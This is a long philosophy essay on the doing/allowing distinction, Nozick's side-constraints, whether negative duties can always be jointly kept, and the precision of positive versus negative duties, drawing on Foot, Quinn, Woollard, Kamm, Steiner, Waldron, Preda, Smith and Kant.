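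These arguments all rely on people's reactions to cases, which can be unreliable. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they told another group that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it, though the outcomes were the same. Some philosophers suspect that people distinguish harming from not helping only because they mind a loss more than a missed gain. Kamm answers with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can get there in time only by running over a sixth healthy person. All six stand to lose their lives rather than miss a gain, yet running over the sixth still seems wrong.

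Woollard concedes that cases can show at most that people treat the distinction as morally significant. When lives are at stake, caring about the distinction might still be what she calls a "fetishistic concern with 'clean hands'". A defender needs to explain why it should matter.

### Quinn's argument from the ownership of one's body

Foot argued that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it because doing harm violates a negative right, allowing it violates at most a positive right, and negative rights are stronger. Liu (2012), in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, objects that Foot never explained why they are stronger and only appealed to intuition about a few cases. Alastair Norcross had suggested that the intuition about rights may itself come from the belief that killing is worse than letting die, in which case Foot's explanation assumes what it is supposed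 to explain.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to supply the missing reason. His argument has the following steps:

1. Positive rights cannot take precedence over negative ones. Suppose they did, so that people should kill two to save one. The two would then be in danger of death and would have positive rights to be saved, which together would outweigh the one person's right. The rule would undermine its own instruction.
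2. So either negative rights take precedence, or the two kinds are equally strong.
3. If they are equally strong, other people may destroy a man's body whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose.
4. He then has no real say over his body. Even when others may not kill him, the reason is that the costs would exceed the benefits, and his own authority has nothing to do with it.
5. Something belongs to a person, morally speaking, only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.
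6. So if the two kinds of right were equally strong, his body would not be his own. It would belong to the human community, which could use it as its overall interests required.
7. But a person's body is his own, so negative rights take precedence.

The right that Quinn defends is a right to decide, so its holder can waive it. If the holder couldn't, harming someone who had asked for it would be as wrong as harming someone who had refused, and the right would give people no special control over themselves. This partly weakens Rachels's complaint about euthanasia. If the patient with throat cancer asks for the injection, Quinn's argument gives his doctor no obvious reason to choose the slower death. The same reply doesn't work for Rachels's case of the babies, because they could not ask for anything.

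A committed consequentialist will reject step 7, or accept it only in the weaker sense that people do best when everyone normally controls their own body. Frances Howard-Snyder's objection is more troublesome because even someone who accepts the whole picture of ownership can make it. Quinn shows that some of a person's rights must hold even when others have greater needs, but he doesn't show that these must be the negative ones. Howard-Snyder observes that one could instead give rights over the upper half of the body priority over rights over the lower half, or separate children's rights from adults' rights. These divisions seem arbitrary, but Quinn's reasoning seems to support them just as well.

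### Woollard's repair

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, accepts the objection and tries to show what is special about the distinction between doing and allowing. She imagines that a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. It seems permissible for Bob to drive on. If the boulder is instead blocking the road, it is not permissible for him to clear his way by pushing it onto Victor. Bob's life and Victor's are at stake in both cases.

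Her explanation starts from an observation of Kamm's. A driver might swerve into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian or to save someone from another danger. The effort is the same in both cases. But the driver who avoids the pedestrian only stops himself from intruding on her, whereas requiring a driver to rescue someone would intrude on him.

Woollard distinguishes two kinds of intrusion, which she calls impositions. A causal imposition occurs when an unbroken chain of substantial facts (as explained earlier) runs from one person's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to another. Pushing the boulder causally imposes on Victor. A normative imposition occurs when morality requires someone to make a substantial fact about his own body or resources true for another person's sake. If Bob had a duty to put his car in front of the boulder, that would be a normative imposition on him,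 because Victor's need would determine how Bob had to use his car.

Woollard then asks what it takes for something to belong to a person. The legal theorist A. M. Honoré listed an owner's rights, including the right to use a thing and the right to possess it, which includes keeping others from interfering with it. Woollard argues that belonging in the moral sense needs a version of both. Bob's car isn't really his if other people may take or dismantle it whenever they need to, or if he must lend it out whenever that would make the world better. Protection from interference gives a constraint against doing harm, and protection of use gives a permission to allow harm. Dividing rights by halves of the body would secure neither protection for the whole body, so Woollard's argument answers Howard-Snyder where Quinn's did not.

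A critic can ask why belonging should protect people only from the harms others do. Woollard considers an alternative, belonging*, that would protect a person's body equally from harms others do and harms others allow. If Victor's body belonged* to him, Bob would have to use his own body to keep Victor's safe, and Victor would have to do the same for everyone else, so nobody would be free to use their body for their own purposes. On her view, someone with a spare umbrella who lets a companion get soaked has not infringed the companion's authority over his own body, because that authority does not extend to the umbrella.

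Neither protection is absolute. Bob must drive a stranger having a heart attack to hospital even if this damages his car, and people may talk even though their voices make other people's eardrums vibrate. Woollard also thinks her account can require people to make large sacrifices in emergencies they come across, and to contribute moderate amounts to aid regularly. But in her view the protections must keep some force when lives are at stake, because if Bob may kill Victor to save himself, Victor's body does not belong to Victor.

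Woollard acknowledges that somebody might see two arguments here rather than one, and her discussion of trees suggests that the constraint against harming and the permission to look after one's own things work separately. A rare tree owns nothing, so damaging it doesn't intrude on anything that belongs to it. Yet destroying the tree to avoid a personal cost seems harder to justify than letting it be destroyed to avoid the same cost, because the permission excuses only inaction. But since the constraint doesn't protect the tree, one may destroy it to save several others, while few people would say that one may kill a person to save several.

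### Reasons that start with the agent

Kamm identifies two properties of letting die that can make it more acceptable than killing. The person who dies loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and the agent would otherwise suffer interference. If Bob pushes the boulder, Victor loses a life that did not depend on Bob, whereas if Bob drives on, Victor loses only what Bob's car would have given him. Kamm thinks the moral difference lies in these properties, which every case of letting die has. Some killings have them too, and are then no harder to justify than letting die. An example might be killing a patient whom the killer is keeping alive.

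According to Liu, Kai Draper thinks positive rights are weaker because they restrict freedom more. A duty to rescue someone rules out everything else the rescuer might have done, while a duty not to hit someone rules out only one sort of action. Liu replies that people also gain from positive rights, and that being thrown a life preserver when you are drowning may make up for having to throw one now and then.

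Rachels made a similar point in a later chapter, also called *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. He argued that the duty to help seems weak when people think of distant strangers or of help that demands a substantial sacrifice, but that anyone standing next to a bathtub in which a child is drowning has a strict duty to lift him out. This is a good objection to any defence that rests only on the burden of helping, because that burden is sometimes tiny. Kamm can still reply that the child loses only what the bystander could have given him, and Quinn can reply that the bystander has nothing to weigh against the child's right to be saved.

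Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction between doing and allowing without appealing to burdens. Someone who holds herself to a moral requirement sees herself as having to regulate her own conduct. Regulating her conduct is something she does, so she already gives what she does more importance than what she merely allows. Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must draw the same distinction. A morality that told people only to make the best use of their causal opportunities would treat them as instruments for producing good outcomes. But people who hold one another responsible think blame can be deserved even when it does no good, so they cannot regard one another purely as instruments.

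The argument is weakest where it moves from regulating one's conduct to distinguishing doing from allowing. Rachels remarked that one can insult a man by not shaking his hand, and that letting someone die can be morally judged like any other act. Jones, too, regulated his conduct when he decided to stand still. In addition, Scheffler argues only that people need some distinction of this kind, which leaves open how much harder harming should be to justify.

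Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* gives a more modest defence based on the limits of human thinking. People cannot consider every harmful consequence of their behaviour, so they have to respond only to harms with some feature that makes them easy to notice. That could excuse somebody who never thought about a distant death, but not Jones, who was watching.

Defences of this kind also have trouble with harms that an agent has set in motion and can still prevent. Suppose a woman poisoned a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it and die unless she warns him. According to Hanna, she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But if an unconscious man is blocking the only road, she may not drive over him, even to warn five people about the tea. So it seems she must give more weight to preventing deaths from her own past acts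 than to preventing other deaths, and more weight still to not killing anyone now. Ingmar Persson finds the special importance of the present mysterious, and calls a special concern for one's own violations of rights "repulsive moral self-indulgence". It is easier to explain why she may not drive over the man by starting with him, since his body is his own whatever she did this morning.

Quinn's argument, Woollard's protection against causal imposition and Kamm's point about what the victim loses all rest on the victim's standing. Scheffler's and Draper's arguments, Woollard's protection of use and Kamm's point about interference rest on the agent's own life and agency. The two groups support different parts of the common-sense view, and they may also differ in whether they apply to a machine. An agent's interest in living his own life can explain why Bob may drive on, but it cannot easily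 explain why he must die when he could save himself by pushing the boulder, because following that rule ends the life he has an interest in living. A defender of the rule therefore needs a reason based on Victor's standing.

### Whether the difference matters to the victim

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that there is no reason why harming should be harder to justify than not helping. Maria is driving to hospital and will die unless she gets there soon. In one case, Wilfred is lying hurt at the roadside and will die unless she stops to help. In another, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get across only by running him over. On the common-sense view, she may leave him at the roadside but must give up her own life rather than drive over him on the bridge.

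Carlsmith supposes that Wilfred does not care whether someone kills him or lets him die. He minds losing his life, his family and everything he loves, but he would give up nothing to change which way he loses them. Carlsmith does not think Wilfred is making a mistake. Anyone who spent money to ensure that a bystander had allowed, rather than caused, any avalanche that crushed Wilfred would do better to give the money to his children. Suppose Maria sees Wilfred from so far away that she can't tell whether she would be killing him or letting him die. Her life depends on which it is, though his death would be equally bad for him either way.

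Carlsmith thinks it is circular to say that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged and that only the killing would wrong him, because this assumes the moral difference it was meant to explain. He suspects that many philosophers instead think Wilfred simply has a stronger claim against being killed, even if nobody has any reason to care about the difference. He finds this view alienating, because Maria would be dying for a rule that serves neither her nor Wilfred.

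Liu's own theory offers one answer to Carlsmith. Liu holds that letting someone die involves two evils, the loss of a life and the loss of the person's authority over it. Killing involves both, plus an unjust interference with that authority. To show that interference is a separate evil, Liu describes a neuroscientist who tries to control somebody's mind with a device that has no effect. The victim loses nothing but can still object. Carlsmith could reply that the victim objects to the attempt to control him, whereas Maria doesn't want to control Wilfred, only to get past him. He could also ask why Wilfred's authority should cover his body on the bridge but not the help he needs at the roadside.

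Woollard's account provides a better reply. Even if Wilfred doesn't care which of two ways he dies, he can still have reason to care whether other people need his permission to destroy his body. He might let a driver run him over to get his own daughter to the hospital, but he would want that to be his decision. Maria takes that decision away from him if she runs him over to save herself, but if she passes him at the roadside, he keeps his say over his body, because what he needs from her is her car and her time. He couldn't have the same say over her car and time unless she lost hers, and he would then owe the same service to everyone else.

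This gives Wilfred a reason to care, but the reason comes from a whole arrangement of protections and permissions, not from anything about his particular death. Carlsmith considers a similar "package deal", in which Maria accepts the constraint in return for permission to save herself, and says it begins to look like a pragmatic justification, one that appeals to the benefits of having a certain practice. He does not object to pragmatic justifications and thinks the case for keeping such norms in everyday life is overwhelming. But they would make the greater stringency of negative duties depend on how well the practice serves the people who live under it, so those duties could become less stringent if circumstances changed. If Woollard is right that a body cannot belong to anyone without these protections, Wilfred has them wherever he and Maria meet.

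## Side-constraints, and whether duties of restraint can all be kept at once

If Wilfred owns his body, Maria may not drive over him to save her own life. Perhaps she may still do it to stop someone else from murdering five people, since the five own their bodies too and killing him would result in fewer violations of ownership overall. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick explained how someone could care a great deal about such violations and still refuse to commit one to prevent several.

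### Constraints and goals

One way to care about rights is to make respect for them a goal. An agent with this goal tries to minimize total violations in society, giving serious ones more weight. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces maximizing happiness with minimizing violations. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning in part of a town. If punishing a man known to be innocent would calm the mob, an official with this goal should punish him.

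Nozick preferred to treat rights as side-constraints. An agent under a side-constraint first rules out every act that would violate it, then picks the remaining act that best serves her goals. The official rules out punishing the innocent man before he compares numbers of deaths. He may still want to reduce the violence, but he must do so by other means.

A side-constraint limits only what the agent herself does. Nozick used this to argue that people could consistently support an imaginary "ultraminimal state", which would keep a monopoly on force but protect only those who bought a protection policy. Its supporters seem inconsistent because they care about rights above all yet leave the poor unprotected. Nozick answered that they are consistent if they think that forcing a man to pay for his neighbour's protection violates his rights, while failing to protect the neighbour violates nobody's.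 He added that their position could be consistent and still be unacceptable.

In a footnote, Nozick considered whether one could turn a constraint back into a goal by having each agent give infinite weight to avoiding her own violations. He dismissed this as a gimmick. The poisoner case from the last section shows that such a goal can also favour the wrong act. If she drove over the unconscious man to warn five people about her tea, she would kill one person instead of five. An agent who wanted to minimise her own killings would do it, but the constraint forbids it. So the goal would have to be even more peculiar, and concern only the killings she commits from now on.

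### Why not commit one violation to prevent five?

Nozick himself acknowledged that if it is so important for nobody to violate a constraint, it seems irrational to refuse to violate it once when doing so would prevent more violations of the same kind. Philosophers now call this the paradox of deontology.

Nozick's answer begins with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. He pointed out that Kant told each agent never to use anyone merely as a means. Kant did not tell people to minimise such use, which someone could do by using one person to prevent the use of several.

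Nozick then asked why nobody may sacrifice a person for a greater social good, when people often accept some harm for a greater benefit. They go to the dentist, for example, to avoid worse pain later. But the patient who suffers at the dentist is also the person who benefits. Society consists only of separate people, so there is no larger person who both suffers Wilfred's death and benefits from the survival of the five. Wilfred has only one life, and he gets nothing in return for losing it.

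The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian does not have to believe in a social entity. She can say that it is rational to keep losses low, whoever bears them, and that the dentist's patient is just the special case in which one person bears them all. To answer her, Nozick has to assume that gains can make up for losses only within a single life. Even this assumption doesn't establish a constraint. It may show that Wilfred has no reason to give up his life for the five, but not that Maria would wrong him by taking it.

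The five are separate people just as much as Wilfred is. Each of them also has only one life and gets nothing in return for losing it.

In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson accused Nozick of a different error, sliding from "some" to "all", or from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can agree that a person is not wholly at other people's disposal and still think that a small loss to him is justified if it spares others a terrible one. Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, the losses of different people can be weighed against each other after all, at least when the numbers are large enough.

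The encyclopedia entry replies that the paradox depends on assuming both that killing is wrong because its results are bad and that the bad results of several killings add up across people. Nozick rejected both assumptions, so he did not contradict himself. But someone who doubts constraints will still want a reason to accept them.

Frances Kamm's reason is that constraints give everyone a higher status. If Maria may kill Wilfred to prevent five murders, then others may kill anyone for this purpose, including the five. If she may not, all six are more inviolable, even if more of them die. The murderer ignores this status but can't reduce it, because it depends on what others may do to a person, not on what actually happens to her. Shelly Kagan replied that people could also have a higher status because others had to do more to save them, and the constraint makes people less "saveable" in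 this sense. Kamm therefore needs a reason to care more about being inviolable than saveable. Fiona Woollard's account of belonging may supply one, since a person lacks authority over her body if others may destroy it whenever this would protect more bodies.

A consequentialist can accept something close to a constraint for practical reasons. People are seldom sure that one murder will prevent five, and those who feel sure are often mistaken or have an interest in believing it. A firm rule against murder might therefore lead to fewer murders than calculating each time. This would explain why Maria should be suspicious of her own reasoning, but not why she should hold back if she knew that one murder would prevent five.

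### How libertarians get from constraints to a rejection of enforced aid

Nozick thought that the separateness of persons supported a constraint against aggression. He argued that any idea powerful enough to defeat the case for maximising the social good would also show that nobody may attack one person to benefit another. On his view, people do not start out with rights to assistance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such rights have to come from some special interaction, most often a contract. People have to acquire even a right to protection from violence.

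He therefore objected to making people help. He claimed that taking the earnings from a certain number of hours' work is like forcing someone to work those hours for another person's purposes. He also argued that a general right to something like life or equal opportunity would need "things and materials and actions" to fulfil it, and that other people may already have rights over all of these. Rights over particular things "fill the space of rights", leaving no room for a right to be in a certain material condition.

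This last argument shows only that a right to be fed cannot exist alongside property rights that have no exceptions. It doesn't show which should give way. Nozick mentioned a "reverse" theory, which would begin with rights to achieve certain goals or to be in a certain condition and let these determine the rest. He said he knew of no serious attempt to state one. *Are There Any Positive Rights?* instead challenges his starting point by arguing that anyone who has a natural right not to be killed must also have a natural right not to be allowed to die.

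Other libertarians have tried to provide the foundations that Nozick left out. Eric Mack starts from the claim that a person does not have to sacrifice herself whenever this would produce the best overall outcome. He then argues that other people may not forcibly stop her from using this permission, so forcing her to help is wrong even when it would do more good than harm. But permissions don't always protect people from interference, since a chess player is permitted to try to win and her opponent is permitted to stop her.

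Jan Narveson, in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), argued from what people could agree to. People with very different values can all expect to gain from a rule that everyone leave everyone else alone, but some would expect to lose from a rule that everyone provide aid. Narveson concluded that helping is admirable but that nobody may force others to do it. The argument is persuasive about large and continuing transfers but less so about throwing a life preserver, because nearly everyone might need one some day and throwing one takes almost no effort.

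Hillel Steiner's version requires redistribution that Nozick would not have wanted. Steiner held that all rights are property rights, so he recognized no separate right to have one's needs met. But according to *An Essay on Rights [Book Review]* (1996), he also denied that people have a natural right to bequeath their property, and concluded that each generation must redistribute natural resources. Everyone would receive an equal share, or its value in money, on reaching adulthood. A rich landowner could therefore have to give up a great deal even if nobody appealed to a duty of aid. Treating rights as constraints doesn't determine how much people must give up, because that depends on what they own to begin with.

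### The argument that prohibitions never conflict

Side-constraints have an advantage over goals because it seems that anyone can avoid violating rights, while nobody can prevent every violation. To state the earlier informal argument formally, let A be the set of acts open to an agent at a given moment, let n be the null action of doing nothing, and let each negative duty i forbid some set of acts Fᵢ.

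1. The null action n is in A.
2. For every negative duty i, n is not in Fᵢ.
3. So n lies outside the union of all the forbidden sets, F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃ and so on.
4. So an agent who chooses n keeps every negative duty.

Positive duties have no such guarantee. Each positive duty j requires an act from some set Rⱼ, and the agent can keep all of them only if some act belongs to every set. For example, a rescuer on a beach sees two drowning swimmers, one to the east and one to the west. Each can stay afloat for five more minutes, and the rescuer needs four minutes to bring either of them in. If he has a duty to save each swimmer, he can keep only one of these duties. Whichever way he goes, he can still refrain from drowning or robbing anyone.

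The same thing happens more slowly with limited time. A woman has ten free hours a week, and several of her neighbours are ill and need three hours of care each. She can look after three of them in nine hours, but four would take twelve. In general, if she has H free hours and m duties that take h hours each, she can keep them all only if mh is no greater than H. Merely refraining takes no time, so h is zero and she can keep any number of duties to refrain.

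Even one positive duty removes the guarantee that all duties can be kept at once. Suppose the rescuer can reach the eastern swimmer only in a boat whose owner has refused to lend it. Unless the emergency creates an exception, he has to break either his duty to rescue her or his duty not to take the boat.

This argument depends on step 2. A duty to save the eastern swimmer is logically equivalent to a prohibition on every act except saving her, so any positive duty can be reworded as a prohibition. The reworded duty differs from an ordinary prohibition only in that doing nothing breaches it. One could define a negative duty as a duty that doing nothing never breaches, which would make step 2 true by definition. But that would leave open whether the duties not to kill, injure and steal are all negative in that sense.

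We can also make positive duties compatible by requiring less. The rescuer can fulfil a duty to save as many people as possible by going in either direction, and the woman with ill neighbours can fulfil a duty to spend ten hours a week helping, however many of them there are. Conflict arises when the agent owes help to each needy person separately. Under the weaker duty, the western swimmer no longer has a claim to be saved, only a claim to be one of the people the rescuer might save.

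Nozick made a related point in reply to the economist Amartya Sen. Two people, A and B, face four possible outcomes, W, X, Y and Z. A has a right to decide between X and Y, and B has a right to decide between Z and W. From best to worst, A ranks the outcomes W, X, Y, Z, and B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. On Sen's account, whoever has the right to decide between two outcomes determines which ranks higher for society. A therefore puts X above Y, and B puts Z above W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so society should too. W then ranks above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W, which is a circle.

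Nozick thought that rights should remove options from the list without affecting how the options are ranked. If A rules out Y and B rules out W, society chooses between X and Z, and there is no circle. But A and B both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so whichever option society chooses, both would rather have one that was ruled out. Nozick concluded that individual rights are "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise their rights as they choose. But he did not show how to assign rights so that one person's choice never uses up what another person needs for hers.

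### When doing nothing breaches a duty

Foot's original trolley case is the best-known counterexample to step 2, although she did not design it as one. The driver of a runaway trolley can only steer from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing explains that Foot saw him as choosing between killing one person and killing five, and thought he was permitted to steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five people only by framing an innocent man and having him killed. Both cases weigh one death against five, but only the judge can avoid killing anyone, because if he does nothing he allows the five deaths without causing them himself.

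If the driver discards every act that would kill someone, as a side-constraint seems to require, he has no options left. Foot's verdict makes sense only if he should then kill as few people as he can. So a defender of side-constraints seems to need something like a utilitarianism of rights when every option violates a right.

The reply that a blameless driver who lets go of the controls does not kill anyone, because the trolley does, is hard to extend to every case in which someone's own body or vehicle is the threat. Nozick imagined a man thrown down a well at a person standing at the bottom. He called the man an "innocent threat" and left open whether the person below may destroy him with a ray gun. If the falling man could save her by twisting slightly to one side, few people would say that he respected her rights by keeping still. Ingmar Persson describes a woman with her finger on a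 trigger who feels the start of a spasm that will fire the gun and kill someone unless she suppresses it. Persson denies that it matters morally whether a twitch is inside or outside her body. On his view, if she failed to suppress the spasm, she would be in much the same position as someone who failed to stop a threat they had nothing to do with. Most people would probably judge her more harshly.

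The poisoner who must warn her victim raises a different problem, because she had an innocent option in the morning and did not take it. If she sits in silence at teatime, her victim dies of her poison. Nathan Hanna argues that her silence would be a failure to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, rather than a killing itself. A defender of step 2 can therefore classify her duty to warn as a positive duty, created by her own wrongdoing, and say that at teatime the null action still breaches no negative duty. This is fair if we assess her conduct minute by minute. But she also has a duty not to have killed anyone by the end of the day, and at teatime she can no longer keep it by doing nothing.

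Alan Donagan, following Thomas Aquinas, thought that cases like hers do not count against a moral theory. He argued that under a sound morality, people can be left with only wrong options if they have already done something wrong, but not otherwise. The poisoner's case fits his view well. The trolley driver's case does not fit it if his brakes failed without warning, unless driving was already wrong because of the risk. Nozick found risk very hard to deal with.

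Promises and dependants usually create positive duties, so they are not exactly counterexamples to step 2. They matter because hardly anyone is without them. A father who does nothing all day breaks his duty to feed his baby. Contracts are especially awkward for libertarians, who accept that people can enforce them. A plumber who has promised two customers on opposite sides of town that he will come at ten on Friday must break one promise. Donagan could say that it was wrong to make the second promise. But suppose the plumber promised to see one customer at nine and the other at eleven, and a flood then closed the only bridge between them. Donagan could say that each promise contained an unspoken exception for floods, but the customers may not have understood it that way.

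### Rights as property that does not overlap

Steiner tried to supply the assignment of rights that Nozick's claim needs. He made compossibility a test that any genuine set of rights must pass. If a proposed set of rights can imply both that somebody may do something and that they may not, at least one of those rights is not genuine. In its discussion of Steiner, *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* compares rights to rights of way on the road, which let drivers get home at a reasonable hour because nobody has to stop at each intersection and argue about whose journey matters more.

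Steiner passes the test by treating every right as a title to particular things at particular places and times. Every action uses some part of the physical world. If no part belongs to two people at the same time, each person can do as she likes with her own parts without using anyone else's. One choir can own the use of a hall from seven to eight on Friday, and another choir from eight to nine. This also resolves the plumber's double booking, because once he has transferred his ten o'clock hour to one customer, he can't transfer it to another. The second customer may have a complaint about being misled, but she has no right to that hour.

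*A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* argues that Steiner's condition, keeping titles separate, is sufficient but not necessary to make rights compatible. For example, suppose a bell-ringer has promised two neighbours that he will ring the church bell at noon. Both have a claim to the same act, and he can satisfy both by ringing once.

In Cato Unbound, David Friedman explains, without relying on any moral theory, why negative rights rarely clash. He argues that people respect one another's rights partly because each person is committed to defending what is hers, even when the losses exceed its value. Britain, for example, accepted heavy losses in a war over a few sparsely inhabited islands near the South Pole because they were its own and because giving them up would have put more valuable territory at risk. Such commitments lead to peace only when people's claims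 rarely overlap, which is true of claims to one's own body but not of claims to be fed by the world at large.

Steiner's solution makes people's rights compatible with one another, but this is a weaker result than the null-action argument was supposed to establish. The six people on the trolley tracks each own a separate body, so their titles don't overlap. Everybody could have respected all six titles if the trolley had never run away, but the driver can't bring that about now.

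Even a person who does nothing has to be somewhere. In his essay on homelessness and freedom, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that if all land were private, a person who owned none and had nobody's permission to be anywhere could not lawfully sleep or even stand in any place, so he would be trespassing even by doing nothing. Steiner's equal shares of natural resources would help such a person, but Nozick's theory gives him no general right to land. Steiner's solution therefore depends on a theory of who owns what, and without one a person cannot tell what she is prohibited from doing.

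### Whether rights conflict anyway

Waldron also doubted that rights should have to pass Steiner's test. His *Rights in Conflict* (1989) uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that a person has a right when some interest of hers is important enough to place other people under duties. Such an interest usually calls for more than one duty. Even the right not to be tortured, which looks purely negative, may give rise to what Waldron calls "waves of duties" in *Rights and human rights*. Besides the duty not to torture, there may be duties to investigate allegations and bring torturers to justice, to train the police, and to organise the security forces so that torture becomes less likely.

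When a right carries several duties, conflicts are more or less inevitable. A government with enough investigators for fifty cases cannot properly investigate eighty allegations of torture. Its officers can still refrain from torturing any of the eighty people, so the null-action argument still holds for the original prohibition. But someone who supports the prohibition because of what torture does to people has the same reason to want the investigations, which compete for staff and money. Waldron accepts that Nozick's constraints avoid serious conflicts, but objects that they do so by leaving out too much that matters.

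Preda (2024) argues that when theories base rights on interests or values, those rights are really goals, which may or may not place duties on particular people, depending on the circumstances. She adds that they lack the peremptory force that is supposed to distinguish a right from an ordinary reason for acting. If she is right, the government with eighty allegations may have eighty goals and too few investigators to meet them all, without yet having a duty to investigate each allegation. Her argument restores consistency among duties, but it leaves the thirty people whose cases go uninvestigated with much less ground for complaint.

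Conflicts between negative and positive rights may be easier to remove. Preda (2015), in *Are There Any Conflicts of Rights?*, adapts the story of Jean Valjean, who steals a loaf in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. In her version, the bread is for a hungry stranger called Aditi. Valjean seems to have a positive duty to feed Aditi and a negative duty not to take the baker's bread. Preda assumes for the sake of argument that both rights are valid, and that general rights place duties on everyone. So the baker also has a duty to feed Aditi, which others may enforce. By taking the bread, Valjean only makes the baker fulfil that duty, and infringes none of the baker's rights.

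Preda's argument reverses Nozick's argument about the space of rights. Nozick gave the baker full ownership of the loaf, which left no room for Aditi's right to food. Preda assumes that Aditi has such a right and lets it limit what the baker owns. Each set of rights is consistent, so we cannot use consistency to choose between them. Preda recognises this, and does not claim to have shown that positive rights exist. Her solution also does not resolve the case of the rescuer with two swimmers, or that of a second hungry stranger when there is only one loaf, because these conflicts are between two positive rights.

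A case of Joel Feinberg's makes it doubtful that the baker's right simply gives way. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks this is justified, but that the hiker owes the owner compensation. If the owner had no right against the break-in, it is hard to see why the hiker would owe him anything. Preda could answer that everyone had a duty to help the hiker, and that an owner who bore the whole cost can ask the others for their share. That explains why the owner should get some money back, but not why it should come from the hiker. The more natural explanation is that the owner kept his right and the hiker was justified in infringing it. If so, rights can conflict even when it is clear what the hiker should do.

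### The agent for whom the guarantee holds

The null-action argument is valid, and it covers an agent that is at rest and has no commitments. The agent must be able to do nothing and must be somewhere it is entitled to be. Neither its body nor anything it has set in motion must be about to harm someone. If breaking a promise or abandoning a dependant counts as harming someone, the agent must also have made no promises and have nobody depending on it. Such an agent can keep all its negative duties, however many there are. It can still fail in a duty of aid, as the rescuer would by sitting on the beach.

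Other agents lose the guarantee, but they can often keep all their negative duties anyway. If there were an empty siding, the trolley driver could steer into it and kill nobody. Most motorists usually have such an option, because their brakes work and stopping is usually safe. A surgeon halfway through an operation can't just stop, because walking away would kill the patient. Whether she still has an innocent option depends on the patient's condition, her skill and how well she prepared before the first cut.

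## How clearly each kind of duty says what to do

An agent who wants an innocent option, like the surgeon halfway through her operation, has to be able to recognise one. Most people think this is easier with prohibitions. In *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith called the rules of justice "precise, accurate, and indispensable" and the rules of the other virtues "loose, vague, and indeterminate". He compared the first to the rules of grammar and the second to critics' advice on writing elegantly. People can learn to write grammatically just by following rules, but they can't learn elegance that way, though the advice may help a little.

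Smith's best illustration is gratitude, which he thought had the most exact rules of any virtue apart from justice. Even the rule that you should return a favour with something at least as valuable leaves much undecided. If a friend nursed you through an illness, you may still not know whether you must nurse him through his, or for how long. If he lent you money, you may not know how much you must lend him, or when. Smith thought no general rule could settle these questions, because the answers depend on both people's characters and circumstances. A person may refuse to lend a halfpenny and still be perfectly grateful, or lend ten times what he received and rightly be called ungrateful.

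Smith valued precision partly because it leaves people less room for excuses. A thief who steals from the rich tells himself that they can spare the money and may never miss it. Smith thought that nobody can trust a man once he starts reasoning like this about justice.

But Smith's example of a precise rule, the duty to repay a debt of ten pounds, is a positive duty. He therefore showed that justice is more exact than generosity, but not that restraint is more exact than help. To test the second claim, we need to compare a duty of restraint with a duty to give help that nobody has promised or contracted to give.

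### Who, for whom, how much and until when

A person under a duty may need to know who has to act, for whom, how much they must do and when they may stop. For the duty not to assault people, the answers are simple. It binds everyone, protects everyone, permits no assault and never ends. Although it lasts for life, a person who is not assaulting anyone is meeting it in full.

What counts as assault is less clear. Boxers hit each other by consent, and passengers on a crowded train push past strangers. In 1984 an English court ruled that the ordinary contact of daily life is not battery, but that a police officer had committed battery by holding a woman's arm to stop her walking away. People can usually deal with this vagueness by staying well clear of anything that might be assault. Someone unsure how hard he may push can avoid pushing at all, and he rarely loses much by it.

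The duty to relieve hunger leaves unclear who must act, whom they must help, how much they must give and when they may stop. Anyone with spare food or money could act, and Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, notes that hundreds of millions of people lack reliable access to basic goods. Collins thinks philosophers cannot yet show that an affluent person owes 10% of her income rather than 20%. There is also no obvious point at which to stop, since the person she feeds today will be hungry tomorrow. A donor who wants to be certain she has done enough therefore has to keep giving, which is expensive.

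This openness is the latitude that Kant attributed to imperfect duties. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he explained that a law prescribing an end rather than particular actions cannot fix exactly how or how much to act for it. He thought people must sacrifice some of their own welfare without expecting anything back, but that a rule of giving up one's own happiness and "true wants" for other people's would contradict itself if everyone followed it. Since people's true wants differ, each person has to judge where the limit lies.

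Scholars disagree about how much latitude this gives. Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend a "rigorist" reading, on which a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty stands in the way. They rely on Kant's statement that a wide duty permits people only to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, treats this as an example of latitude, not a complete account of it. On Galvin's reading, people may choose which acts of kindness to perform and how much to do, and may sometimes do nothing in order to pursue their own happiness.

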